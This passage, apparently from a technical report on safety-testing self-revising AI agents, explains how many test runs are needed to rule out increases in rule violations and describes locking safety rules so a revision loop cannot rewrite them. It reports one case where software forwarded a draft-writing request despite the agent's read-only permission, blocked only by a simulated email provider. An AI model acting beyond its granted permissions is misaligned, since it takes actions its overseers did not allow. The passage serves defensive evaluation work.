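where $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error of the difference, $\delta$ is the largest acceptable increase, and $c_0$ is the original version. Comparing with the original prevents many small increases from adding up.

If both versions violate a rule 5% of the time, a test that must rule out a five-point increase needs about 235 independent runs of each version to give the revision an 80% chance of passing. Rare harms require even more runs. Zero violations in 84 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 3.5%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation. Testing many revisions against the same cases would weaken these guarantees, as it does for task scores.

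A developer can avoid some of this testing by preventing the revision loop from changing safety rules. In *ETA* (2026), a system for robots, the model can propose new skills but can't rewrite the controllers or safety rules, and the gate rejects any update that causes a safety regression. Such fixed controls need their own tests. The Kicker team found that its software forwarded a request to write a draft although the agent had read-only permission, and the request failed only because the simulated email provider refused it.
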